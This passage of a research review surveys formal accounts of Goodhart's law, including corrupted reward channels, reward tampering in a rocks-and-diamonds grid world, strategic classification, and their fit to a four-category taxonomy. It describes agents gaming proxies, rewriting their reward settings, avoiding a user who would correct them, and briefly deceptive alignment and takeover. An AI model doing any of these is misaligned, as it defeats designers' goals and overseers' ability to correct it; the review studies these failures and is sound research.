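The theorem assumes that people prefer whichever run comes closer to optimal play. In the experiments, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues instead simulated noisy preferences based on total reward, so the theorem doesn't strictly cover their results.

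They also compared their method with Laidlaw and colleagues' penalties and got better results, even when the reference policy wasn't good enough for a penalty to work well. However, their method used extra preference data, which the penalty applied to the original proxy did not. Their method also worked with a randomly initialised reference policy, but the guarantee means very little in that case because doing at least as well as a random policy is easy.

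Their repair method concentrates on transitions that the proxy overrates. An optimiser favours overrated actions but merely tends to miss underrated ones. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues report that in 2026 Shang and co-authors identified these overestimates as the harmful errors in a proxy. A correlation, however, treats overestimates and underestimates alike.

### A goal plus a discrepancy

Another group of definitions uses correlation without any policies or states. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, write the measure as

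M = G + ξ

where G is the goal and ξ is a discrepancy, usually independent of G. To optimise is to keep only the options with the highest M, and they ask what happens to the correlation between M and G among those options. As in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, the law is weak if this correlation fades to zero and strong if it turns negative.

The outcome depends on the tail of the discrepancy, meaning how quickly errors become rarer as they get larger. Suppose the goal is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and the discrepancy has a standard deviation of 0.1. The overall correlation between measure and goal is then 0.94, whatever the shape of the discrepancy's distribution. The table gives the average goal among the selected options for three shapes. El-Mhamdi and Hoang analyse the exponential and power-law cases for this goal, and the table adds the normal case for comparison. In the power-law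 case, doubling the size of an error makes errors at least that large 16 times rarer.

| Options selected | Normal discrepancy | Exponential discrepancy | Power-law discrepancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 10 percent | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| Top 1 percent | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.83 |
| Top 0.1 percent | 0.97 | 0.90 | 0.74 |
| Top one in a million | 0.98 | 0.90 | 0.55 |
| Limit | 1 | 0.90 | 0.50 |

When the discrepancy is normally distributed, very large errors are so rare that an extreme score still requires a high goal value. When it follows a power law, one huge error can produce an extreme score with almost any goal value, so the selected options end up no better than average. When it is exponential, the two effects balance, and extra selection doesn't change the goal value.

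As a rough rule, El-Mhamdi and Hoang warn that when the discrepancy has thick tails and the overall correlation is ρ, selecting a fraction of options smaller than √(1/ρ² − 1) can be counterproductive. At a correlation of 0.9, this threshold is about half of all options, and selecting the top 1 percent safely would need a correlation of 0.99995. The rule looks cautious for the power-law column, where the threshold is 35 percent but the average goal value keeps rising until the selected fraction shrinks to about 10 percent.

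The correlation can also fade while selection still improves the goal. In the normal column, the correlation among the selected options tends to zero, but the goal still approaches its maximum. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) therefore look at the average value of the goal as well as the correlation.

| Form | Correlation among the selected options | Average goal as selection increases |
|---|---|---|
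| No Goodhart effect | Stays positive | Approaches its maximum |
| Benign | Fades to zero | Approaches its maximum |
| Weak | Not specified | Stays below some level short of the maximum |
| Strong | Not specified | Falls to its minimum |

"Weak" and "strong" mean different things in the 2024 and 2025 papers. The power-law column is strong in the 2024 sense because the correlation turns negative, but only weak in the 2025 sense because the goal's average value falls to 0.5, not 0. The 2025 categories also overlap, since a goal that falls to its minimum also stays short of its maximum.

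When Majka and El-Mhamdi let the discrepancy depend on the goal, the normal case stays benign, but the dependence changes how much goal value comes with a high score. With a goal variance of 1 and a discrepancy variance of 0.25, the goal value is about 0.8 times the score when the score is very high. This ratio falls to 0.71 if the covariance between goal and discrepancy is 0.25, and rises to 1 if it is −0.25. The correlation among the top options rises when the ratio falls, so a higher correlation can accompany a worse result.

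In their other case, large errors occur mainly where the goal is low. The average goal among options scoring above m then falls toward zero as m grows, roughly as (η/m)^(b−1), where η is the smallest possible error and a larger b means a thinner tail. If η is 1 and m is 100, the average goal is about 0.0001 when b is 3 and 0.000001 when b is 4. The thinner tail is worse here because an error of a given size requires an even lower goal. Thick tails are therefore more dangerous when errors are independent of the goal, but not in general.

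El-Mhamdi and Hoang had already shown that when the error depends on the goal, selecting on the proxy can lower the goal's value without limit. In one of their examples, the error averages zero and has the same variance at every value of the goal, but its tail is thickest where the goal's value is lowest. As selection gets stronger, the average value of the goal falls towards minus infinity.

Majka and El-Mhamdi write that earlier work by Manheim and Garrabrant usefully separated cases while "not fully formalising the problem", but they don't say which parts were missing. Their own model has no adversary, which they leave to future work, and it doesn't distinguish selecting an option from intervening on it. They cite as related work a NeurIPS 2024 paper by Thomas Kwa, Drake Thomas and Adrià Garriga-Alonso, which showed that a KL penalty can also fail when reward errors are thick-tailed.

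### Causes and degrees

Extremal Goodhart is the closest of the four categories to Laidlaw and colleagues' account. They say that optimisation leads to states and actions that the reference policy rarely or never reaches, where the correlation breaks down. The car parked on the slip road and the circling boat both fit this description. The reference policy also gives a precise meaning to the familiar range, which the taxonomy did not define precisely.

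But the definition requires only that the optimised policy do worse than the reference, not that the correlation break down. For example, the proxy [1, 0, 0] rewards only the attic, and the reference robot cleans each room half the time. Cleaning only the attic has the highest proxy return, but its true return of 1 is below the reference's 1.5, so the proxy is hackable. The reference robot itself cleans only the attic one time in eight, so the proxy fails because it ignores the other two rooms, not because the behaviour is unfamiliar.

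Garrabrant models regressional Goodhart as goal plus discrepancy, U = V + X, and his case with normal distributions is benign in Majka and El-Mhamdi's terms. Laidlaw and colleagues' definition mostly excludes regressional Goodhart. If the discrepancy is independent of the goal, a better option is always at least as likely to be selected as a worse one, even when the discrepancy has a power-law tail. Optimisation therefore can't do worse on average than a reference policy that chooses at random from the same options. This exclusion brings the definition close to the narrower one that the taxonomy's forum critic wanted.

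"Strong", "weak" and "benign" describe how bad the result is, not why it happened. All three columns of the discrepancy table have the same cause, an independent error that selection favours, but the outcomes range from harmless to useless. El-Mhamdi and Hoang describe the 2018 taxonomy as an attempt to separate root causes, but they grade outcomes within one of its categories.

The same grade can also have several causes. In the strong case, large errors go with low values of the goal. The programmer paid by the line might produce this pattern, because padding the code takes time away from improving it. Two attributes competing for a shared budget might also produce it. Garrabrant would call the programmer's case adversarial, but the taxonomy has no name for the budget case.

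In El-Mhamdi and Hoang's simulation of a recommender system, the discrepancy between measure and goal has yet another cause, which is that the designers' measure underestimates how much past recommendations change what the user wants. Across 100,000 versions of the algorithm, the measure and the goal had a correlation of 0.8, but the version that scored highest on the measure scored only 986 on the goal, when the best available score was 56,539. El-Mhamdi and Hoang note that the discrepancy seems to have a thick tail, and they call the example suggestive rather than compelling. The thick tail describes the pattern of the errors, but to fix them the designers would have to correct their model of the user.

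Knowing the cause may also help someone predict the grade. At the top 10 percent, the three columns of the discrepancy table are almost identical, so someone who has selected no harder than that can't tell which column applies. If the errors come from small slips by human raters, very large errors are unlikely. If they come from a bug that can award unlimited points, the power-law column is a better guide.

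## Where were the causal and adversarial mechanisms formalised?

The definitions so far mostly describe a single optimiser with a fixed reward function, which leaves little room for causal or adversarial Goodhart. Causal Goodhart depends on the difference between finding that a proxy is high and making it high. In an MDP, a policy's expected return is by definition what an agent gets, on average, by carrying the policy out. Every policy is therefore already an intervention, and nobody has to guess from a correlation what it would do. (Laidlaw and colleagues do start from a correlation, but its value is the same whatever causes it.)

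Adversarial Goodhart needs a second agent who reacts to the proxy. An MDP can include other people, but only as part of the transition probabilities, which don't change when the designer picks a different reward function. If an employer models job applicants this way, and 30 percent of them cram for a test that doesn't count, then 30 percent will still cram in the model when hiring depends on the test.

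To represent these mechanisms, researchers therefore had to add something to the model, such as a hidden variable or people who respond to the rule.

### A barometer with a button

*Causal Campbell-Goodhart's law and Reinforcement Learning* (Ashton, 2020) gives a small example of causal Goodhart. (Campbell's law is a social science adage similar to Goodhart's law.) A dog in Scotland wants to go for a walk and must decide whether to wear its coat. High air pressure usually brings sun and low pressure rain. The dog can't see the pressure, but it can see a barometer that is right 90 percent of the time. The barometer has a button that sets the reading to high without affecting the weather.

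The dog gets 8 points for walking in the sun without a coat, 4 for wearing the coat in the rain, and −8 for either wrong choice. It loses 1 point each time it waits or presses the button, and γ is 0.95. In the first experiment, the pressure at each step is high or low with equal probability.

After a genuine high reading, the chance of sun is 82 percent, so leaving without the coat is worth 8 × 0.82 − 8 × 0.18 = 5.12. After a press, the high reading carries no information, so the chance of sun is 50 percent and leaving without the coat is worth 0. When the barometer reads low, the dog's options compare as follows.

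| What the dog does | Value if all high readings were equally informative | Actual value |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves at once with the coat | 1.84 | 1.84 |
| Waits for a genuine high reading, then leaves without the coat | 2.73 | 2.73 |
| Presses the button, then leaves without the coat | 3.86 | −1 |

Ashton trained two standard deep reinforcement learning algorithms ten times each. DQN, which learns from stored past experience, learned to press the button every time and averaged 2.05 points. A2C, which learns only from what its current policy does, learned to wait every time and averaged 4.15. The algorithms differed in the same way in a second experiment, where the pressure tended to persist. When the dog could see the pressure, neither algorithm pressed the button.

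Ashton suggests that DQN failed because its memory doesn't record whether the dog had just pressed the button, so rewards that followed genuine readings got mixed up with those that followed false ones. This explanation is plausible but untested, since the two algorithms differ in other ways. Ashton also notes that adding previous actions to the state might solve the problem.

This isn't reward hacking, because the dog's proxy reward and true reward are the same function, which makes the pair unhackable and the angle between them zero. The barometer is a proxy for the weather, and the dog's mistake is in what it has learned about the world.

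*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) suits this case better because its definition compares returns under a correct model of the environment and a wrong one. The last two columns of the table are such a pair, and they rank pressing and waiting in opposite orders. But the definition covers any error in the model, not just causal ones.

### Corrupted rewards

Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, had already formalised what happens when the measurement itself is wrong. Their corrupt-reward MDP gives each state s a true reward Ṙ(s) between 0 and 1, but the agent observes

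R̂(s) = C_s(Ṙ(s))

where C is a corruption function. In one of their examples, a household robot discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor. In the shower, C returns 1 whatever the true reward is. They use the same function for the boat in the lagoon and for an agent that hijacks its own reward channel.

They measure performance by regret, which is how much less true reward an agent collects than the best policy would. If any true reward and any corruption are possible, they prove that every agent's worst-case regret is at least half of the largest worst-case regret any agent could have. The proof pairs each environment with a mirror image in which the true reward is 1 − Ṙ(s) instead of Ṙ(s), and the corruption function is changed to keep the observed reward the same. The agent therefore behaves the same way in both, but its true rewards in the two add up to 1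 per step, so it can do well in one only by doing badly in the other.

The result is less discouraging than it sounds, because it allows observed rewards to be unrelated to true ones. Everitt and colleagues therefore also consider environments where at most q states are corrupt. Even then, an agent that treats observed reward only as evidence about true reward can do almost as badly as possible, since it may be unable to tell which states are corrupt.

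One solution is for the agent to learn about a state's reward from other states. For example, the robot could ask a person in the kitchen whether standing in the shower is a good idea. If the agent can observe each state's reward either from a state known to be safe or from more than 2q different states, it can eventually learn every true reward. In the second case, it does so by majority vote.

The other solution is quantilization, the random choice among high-scoring options that Garrabrant recommended for extremal Goodhart. If 0.1 percent of states are corrupt, high true rewards are common, and the agent can stay in any state, its average regret is at most about 0.06 per step. In a small 2017 experiment, four good tiles each gave a reward of 0.9, and a corrupt tile appeared to give 1 but actually gave 0. Ordinary Q-learning averaged a true reward of 0.009, while the quantilizing agents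 averaged between 0.67 and 0.77. With only one good tile, the quantilizing agents averaged 0.05 to 0.38 because they had fewer good options to choose from.

Mancuso, Kisielewski and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Spiky Corruption in Markov Decision Processes*, later gave an algorithm that finds the corrupt states if the corruption is "spiky" enough, and tested it in two simple grid worlds.

A corrupt-reward MDP specifies which rewards are wrong but not why. Everitt and colleagues note in a footnote that they could have defined it with a true and an observed reward function, the same pair that Skalse and colleagues compare. The corruption function is also fixed. The robot can walk into the shower, but the model does not represent the wiring of its sensor separately. Everitt and colleagues left for later work the case where the agent can influence the corruption.

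### Diagrams of the reward process

*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) uses causal influence diagrams to study that problem. These diagrams consist of nodes joined by arrows that never form a loop. Some nodes represent the agent's decisions, some represent the rewards it tries to maximise, and the rest represent other facts about the world. Arrows into a decision show what the agent knows when it decides, and all other arrows show causal influence.

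An agent has an instrumental goal to cause an event if it can do so and the event would increase its observed reward. In a causal diagram, influencing something can be such a goal only if that thing lies on a path of arrows from a decision to a reward. The diagram can therefore rule out an incentive to tamper, but it can't prove that one exists, because an arrow means only that one thing may affect another.

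To model tampering, they make the reward function part of what can change:

observed reward at step t = R(S_t; Θ_t)

intended reward at step t = R(S_t; Θ*)

Here S_t is the state, Θ_t is the setting of the reward function that the computer is running, and Θ* is the setting that the designer intended. An action can raise the observed reward either by changing the state, as the designer wants, or by changing Θ_t.

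Their main example is a grid world with rocks and diamonds. The user wants diamonds in a goal area and no rocks, but the reward function is initially reversed. The agent can pass the user, who corrects the function, or step on special tiles that switch the values for rocks and diamonds between −1 and +1. The following table shows what three kinds of agent do, using invented numbers for one rock and one diamond.

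| Agent | What it does | Observed reward per step | Intended reward per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximises whatever reward it will observe | Sets both values to +1 and brings in both objects | 2 | 0 |
| Maximises its current reward function and plans for later changes to it | Avoids the user and brings in the rock | 1 | −1 |
| Maximises its current reward function and ignores later changes to it | Lets the user correct it and brings in the diamond | 1 | 1 |

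The second agent judges the future by its current reward function, so it has no reason to make that function more generous. It still has a reason to protect the function, because a corrected agent would stop gathering rocks. The third agent plans as if its current function would guide all its later actions, so it gains nothing by avoiding the user. This result assumes that the reward function affects the world only through the agent's actions, and that rewards depend on the state rather than on the function's later settings.

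Everitt and colleagues also consider an agent that treats what the user tells it as evidence about Θ*. The agent visits the user as soon as possible, but it might interrogate the user by force to learn more. The designer also has to specify how the user's statements relate to what the user wants.

They use similar diagrams for agents that corrupt the information going into the reward function, as the robot hand in front of the camera did. But they exclude agents that exploit a badly written reward function without interfering with it, so they don't cover the boat race.

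They also point out that nobody can identify tampering with the reward function from a standard MDP alone. Someone has to specify which part of the environment counts as the reward function, and which behaviour, such as avoiding the user, breaks the designer's assumptions. With the same states, transitions and rewards, a tile could be a reward setting or an ordinary light switch. The definition by Skalse and colleagues compares only returns, so it can include tampering as a special case of reward hacking but can't distinguish it from other cases. Researchers can make that distinction with the diagrams, and can also use them to find a remedy, which is to redesign the agent so that no path to its reward passes through the reward function's settings.

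### An applicant and a test

Research on strategic classification adds the second agent. It studies rules that sort people, such as loan or hiring decisions, when people can change how they appear to the rule. In the usual model, which Miller, Milli and Hardt (2019), in *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise*, also use, a person with features x faces a rule f and chooses the change a that maximises

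f(x + a) − c(a; x)

where c is the cost of the change. Computer scientists had often treated all such changes as gaming. Miller and colleagues, whose paper appeared at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2020, separate gaming from improvement by asking what happens to Y, the quality that the rule is supposed to predict. The improvement that a rule produces is

I(f) = (average Y after people respond) − (average Y before)

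If I(f) is above zero, the rule encourages improvement, and otherwise it encourages gaming. (Taken literally, a rule that nobody responds to encourages gaming.)

Suppose an employer hires by test score. Studying raises an applicant's skill, and skill raises the score, but the applicant can also raise the score directly by learning test tricks. One of Miller and colleagues' examples has this structure. In it, the applicant gains one unit for each extra point, and a change of s in study and z in the score costs

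½ × (A·s² + 2B·s·z + D·z²), with A·D − B² = 1

The applicant's best response is to change study by −B and the score by A. Each unit of study adds one unit of skill. In the invented cases below, A is always 1, so the score rises by 1 point.

| Situation | B | Change in score | Change in skill | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test tricks and study don't affect each other's cost | 0 | +1 | 0 | Gaming |
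| Studying makes a higher score cheaper to get | −0.5 | +1 | +0.5 | Improvement |
| Learning test tricks makes studying more costly | +0.5 | +1 | −0.5 | Gaming |

An employer who saw only the scores couldn't tell these applicants apart. The causal diagram is the same in all three rows, so knowing it isn't enough either. The score doesn't cause skill in any row, but in the second row, rewarding the score makes people more skilled. The employer has to know both which changes raise skill and which changes people will find worthwhile.

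Miller and colleagues' main theorem is that designing rules that encourage improvement is at least as hard as working out what causes what. For example, good engineers might tend to contribute to open-source software because contributing builds skill, or because skilled people contribute more. A procedure for designing incentives can settle which, if it is set to find a rule that raises skill when contributions are the only thing people can easily change. If it finds such a rule, contributing builds skill. If it correctly reports that none exists, skill leads people to contribute. One such test for each pair of linked variables gives the direction of every causal arrow, which observational data alone generally can't do. The proof assumes that changing a cause can always improve its effect on average.

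They conclude that any successful attempt to encourage improvement must have solved a causal inference problem. The theorem supports a slightly weaker claim, because it concerns a procedure that gets every such problem right and gives up when it should. An employer could pick a good test by luck, without inferring anything. In their closing discussion, they claim only that attempts without causal reasoning are unlikely to succeed.

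*Causal Strategic Classification* (2023) drops an assumption that earlier work usually made, that outcomes stay the same when people change their features. It distinguishes features that cause the outcome, features that are only correlated with it, and features that nobody observes. Its learning algorithm has to account for how people respond to the classification rule and how those responses change outcomes.

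Hennessy and Goodhart also model people altering their own data at a cost, but they focus on accurate prediction. Suppose the employer predicts skill by multiplying the test score by a slope β, and an applicant gains one unit for each unit of predicted skill. If adding m points through test tricks costs m²/2, the applicant adds β points, and the prediction is too high by β × β. With a slope of 0.5, the error is 0.25, and halving the slope cuts it to about 0.06.

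With several measurements, the errors add up to the sum of the squared slopes. Ridge regression, a standard statistical method, penalises this sum, usually to stop a model from fitting noise. Hennessy and Goodhart show that quadratic manipulation costs give a second reason to use it. As the cost function gets steeper, their result approaches the lasso, another standard method, which penalises the absolute sizes of the slopes. If costs depend on the percentage by which people change a number, neither penalty is right. When costs are known, Hennessy and Goodhart therefore propose judging each candidate rule on training data altered as people would alter it in response to that rule.

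These models fit David Manheim's view that multi-agent failures are single-agent failures caused by other people, since the applicant who learns test tricks is both an adversarial and a causal case. But the models cover only the milder cases in Garrabrant's adversarial category. The applicant wants the job and does not want to harm the employer, whereas Garrabrant's most serious example was an AI system that behaves well until it is strong enough to take over.

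*Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) doesn't formalise the adversarial mechanism, because its worst-case reward represents the designer's uncertainty rather than another agent with a goal.

### Does tampering count as causal Goodhart?

Krakovna and Kumar (2019) tried to connect the taxonomy with specification problems in their forum post *Classifying specification problems as variants of Goodhart's Law*. They started from an existing classification that separates what the designer wants, the objective the designer states, and the objective the agent's behaviour reveals. They added two levels between these three, which gives four gaps where something can go wrong.

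| Gap | Kind of problem | Category |
|---|---|---|
| From the designer's wishes to the best objective that the chosen formalism allows | The formalism can't express everything | Regressional |
| From that objective to the one the designer states | Specification gaming and side effects | Extremal |
| From the stated objective to the code that runs | Tampering | Causal |
| From the code to the agent's behaviour | Robustness problems, such as unsafe exploration | None |

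They classify tampering as causal because of the diagram U* → U ← W. The true goal U* and another variable, W, both affect the proxy U, and the agent changes W. In the rocks and diamonds world, the agent can raise the reward by delivering diamonds or by switching the value of rocks.

But the boat race fits the same diagram, since both racing and circling raise the score, and Krakovna and Kumar classify it as extremal Goodhart, a case of regime change. The diagram therefore cannot distinguish tampering from gaming. Tampering differs in that W is part of the machinery that produces the reward, and as Everitt and colleagues point out, the designer has to specify what counts as part of that machinery.

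Garrabrant's own test for causal Goodhart doesn't settle the matter either, because the result depends on which runs someone selects from. As with the boat race, the failure disappears if they select only among ordinary runs, which here means runs that never touch the reward settings, but it remains if they select among everything an agent could do.

Tampering can reasonably be called causal, since the agent raises the proxy in a way that bypasses the goal. But it can also be extremal, because people who checked the reward function against ordinary behaviour would rarely have seen anyone reprogram it. The causal category also covers more than reward tampering, since Ashton's dog interfered only with a barometer.

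Krakovna and Kumar couldn't assign adversarial Goodhart to one place. They reasoned that an adversary can exploit any difference between the proxy and the goal, so adversarial Goodhart could appear anywhere between the designer's wishes and the running code. They matched it to deceptive alignment, in which a trained system with its own aims behaves well during training so that it can pursue them later. This is close to Garrabrant's example of the AI system that waits. The rock-gathering agent that avoids its user is similar in that its current aim conflicts with the user's, but it doesn't pretend to want diamonds.

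They were also unsure about the line between regressional and extremal Goodhart, because a badly chosen formalism could produce either.

### Where the ideas came from

Ashton is the only one of the following four works to cite the taxonomy, and none of them cites the forum post.

| Work | What it formalises | 2018 taxonomy paper cited? | Main sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everitt and colleagues (2017) | Corrupted rewards | No, the work came first | Reinforcement learning and AI safety |
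| Everitt and colleagues (2019) | Reward tampering | No | Causal inference and AI safety |
| Miller and colleagues (2019) | Gaming and improvement | No | Causal inference, economics and strategic classification |
| Ashton (2020) | Causal Goodhart | Yes | The taxonomy, causal inference and reinforcement learning |

The paper on corrupted rewards first appeared in May 2017, about seven months before Garrabrant's post. It mentions Goodhart's law, without a reference, as a justification for quantilization.

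The missing citation in the 2019 paper on tampering is more informative. Victoria Krakovna and Ramana Kumar co-wrote the paper and published their mapping in August 2019, the same month the paper first appeared. They thanked Tom Everitt, the paper's first author, for feedback on the mapping. So these researchers knew the taxonomy well and had already decided where tampering belonged in it. They still left it out of the paper, even in the March 2021 revision, which cites two other works that Garrabrant co-wrote. The paper's definitions and claims rest on causal diagrams, and naming the category would have added nothing to them.

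Miller and colleagues took their definition of improvement from research on causal effects. It resembles the effect of a treatment on the people who receive it. The idea that a bad measure can still encourage the right effort comes from economics. In their example, this depends on the two activities taking less effort together than separately, which they connect to a 1991 paper by Bengt Holmstrom and Paul Milgrom on employees with several tasks.

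Ashton took one subtype from the taxonomy, the manipulation of a metric, and built an environment around it. He wrote that, as far as he knew, AI researchers had not explicitly identified causal Goodhart effects when discussing failures. Krakovna and Kumar had done so a year earlier in a forum post, which Ashton doesn't cite. Karwowski and colleagues cite Ashton's paper, but their geometry doesn't accommodate hidden variables.
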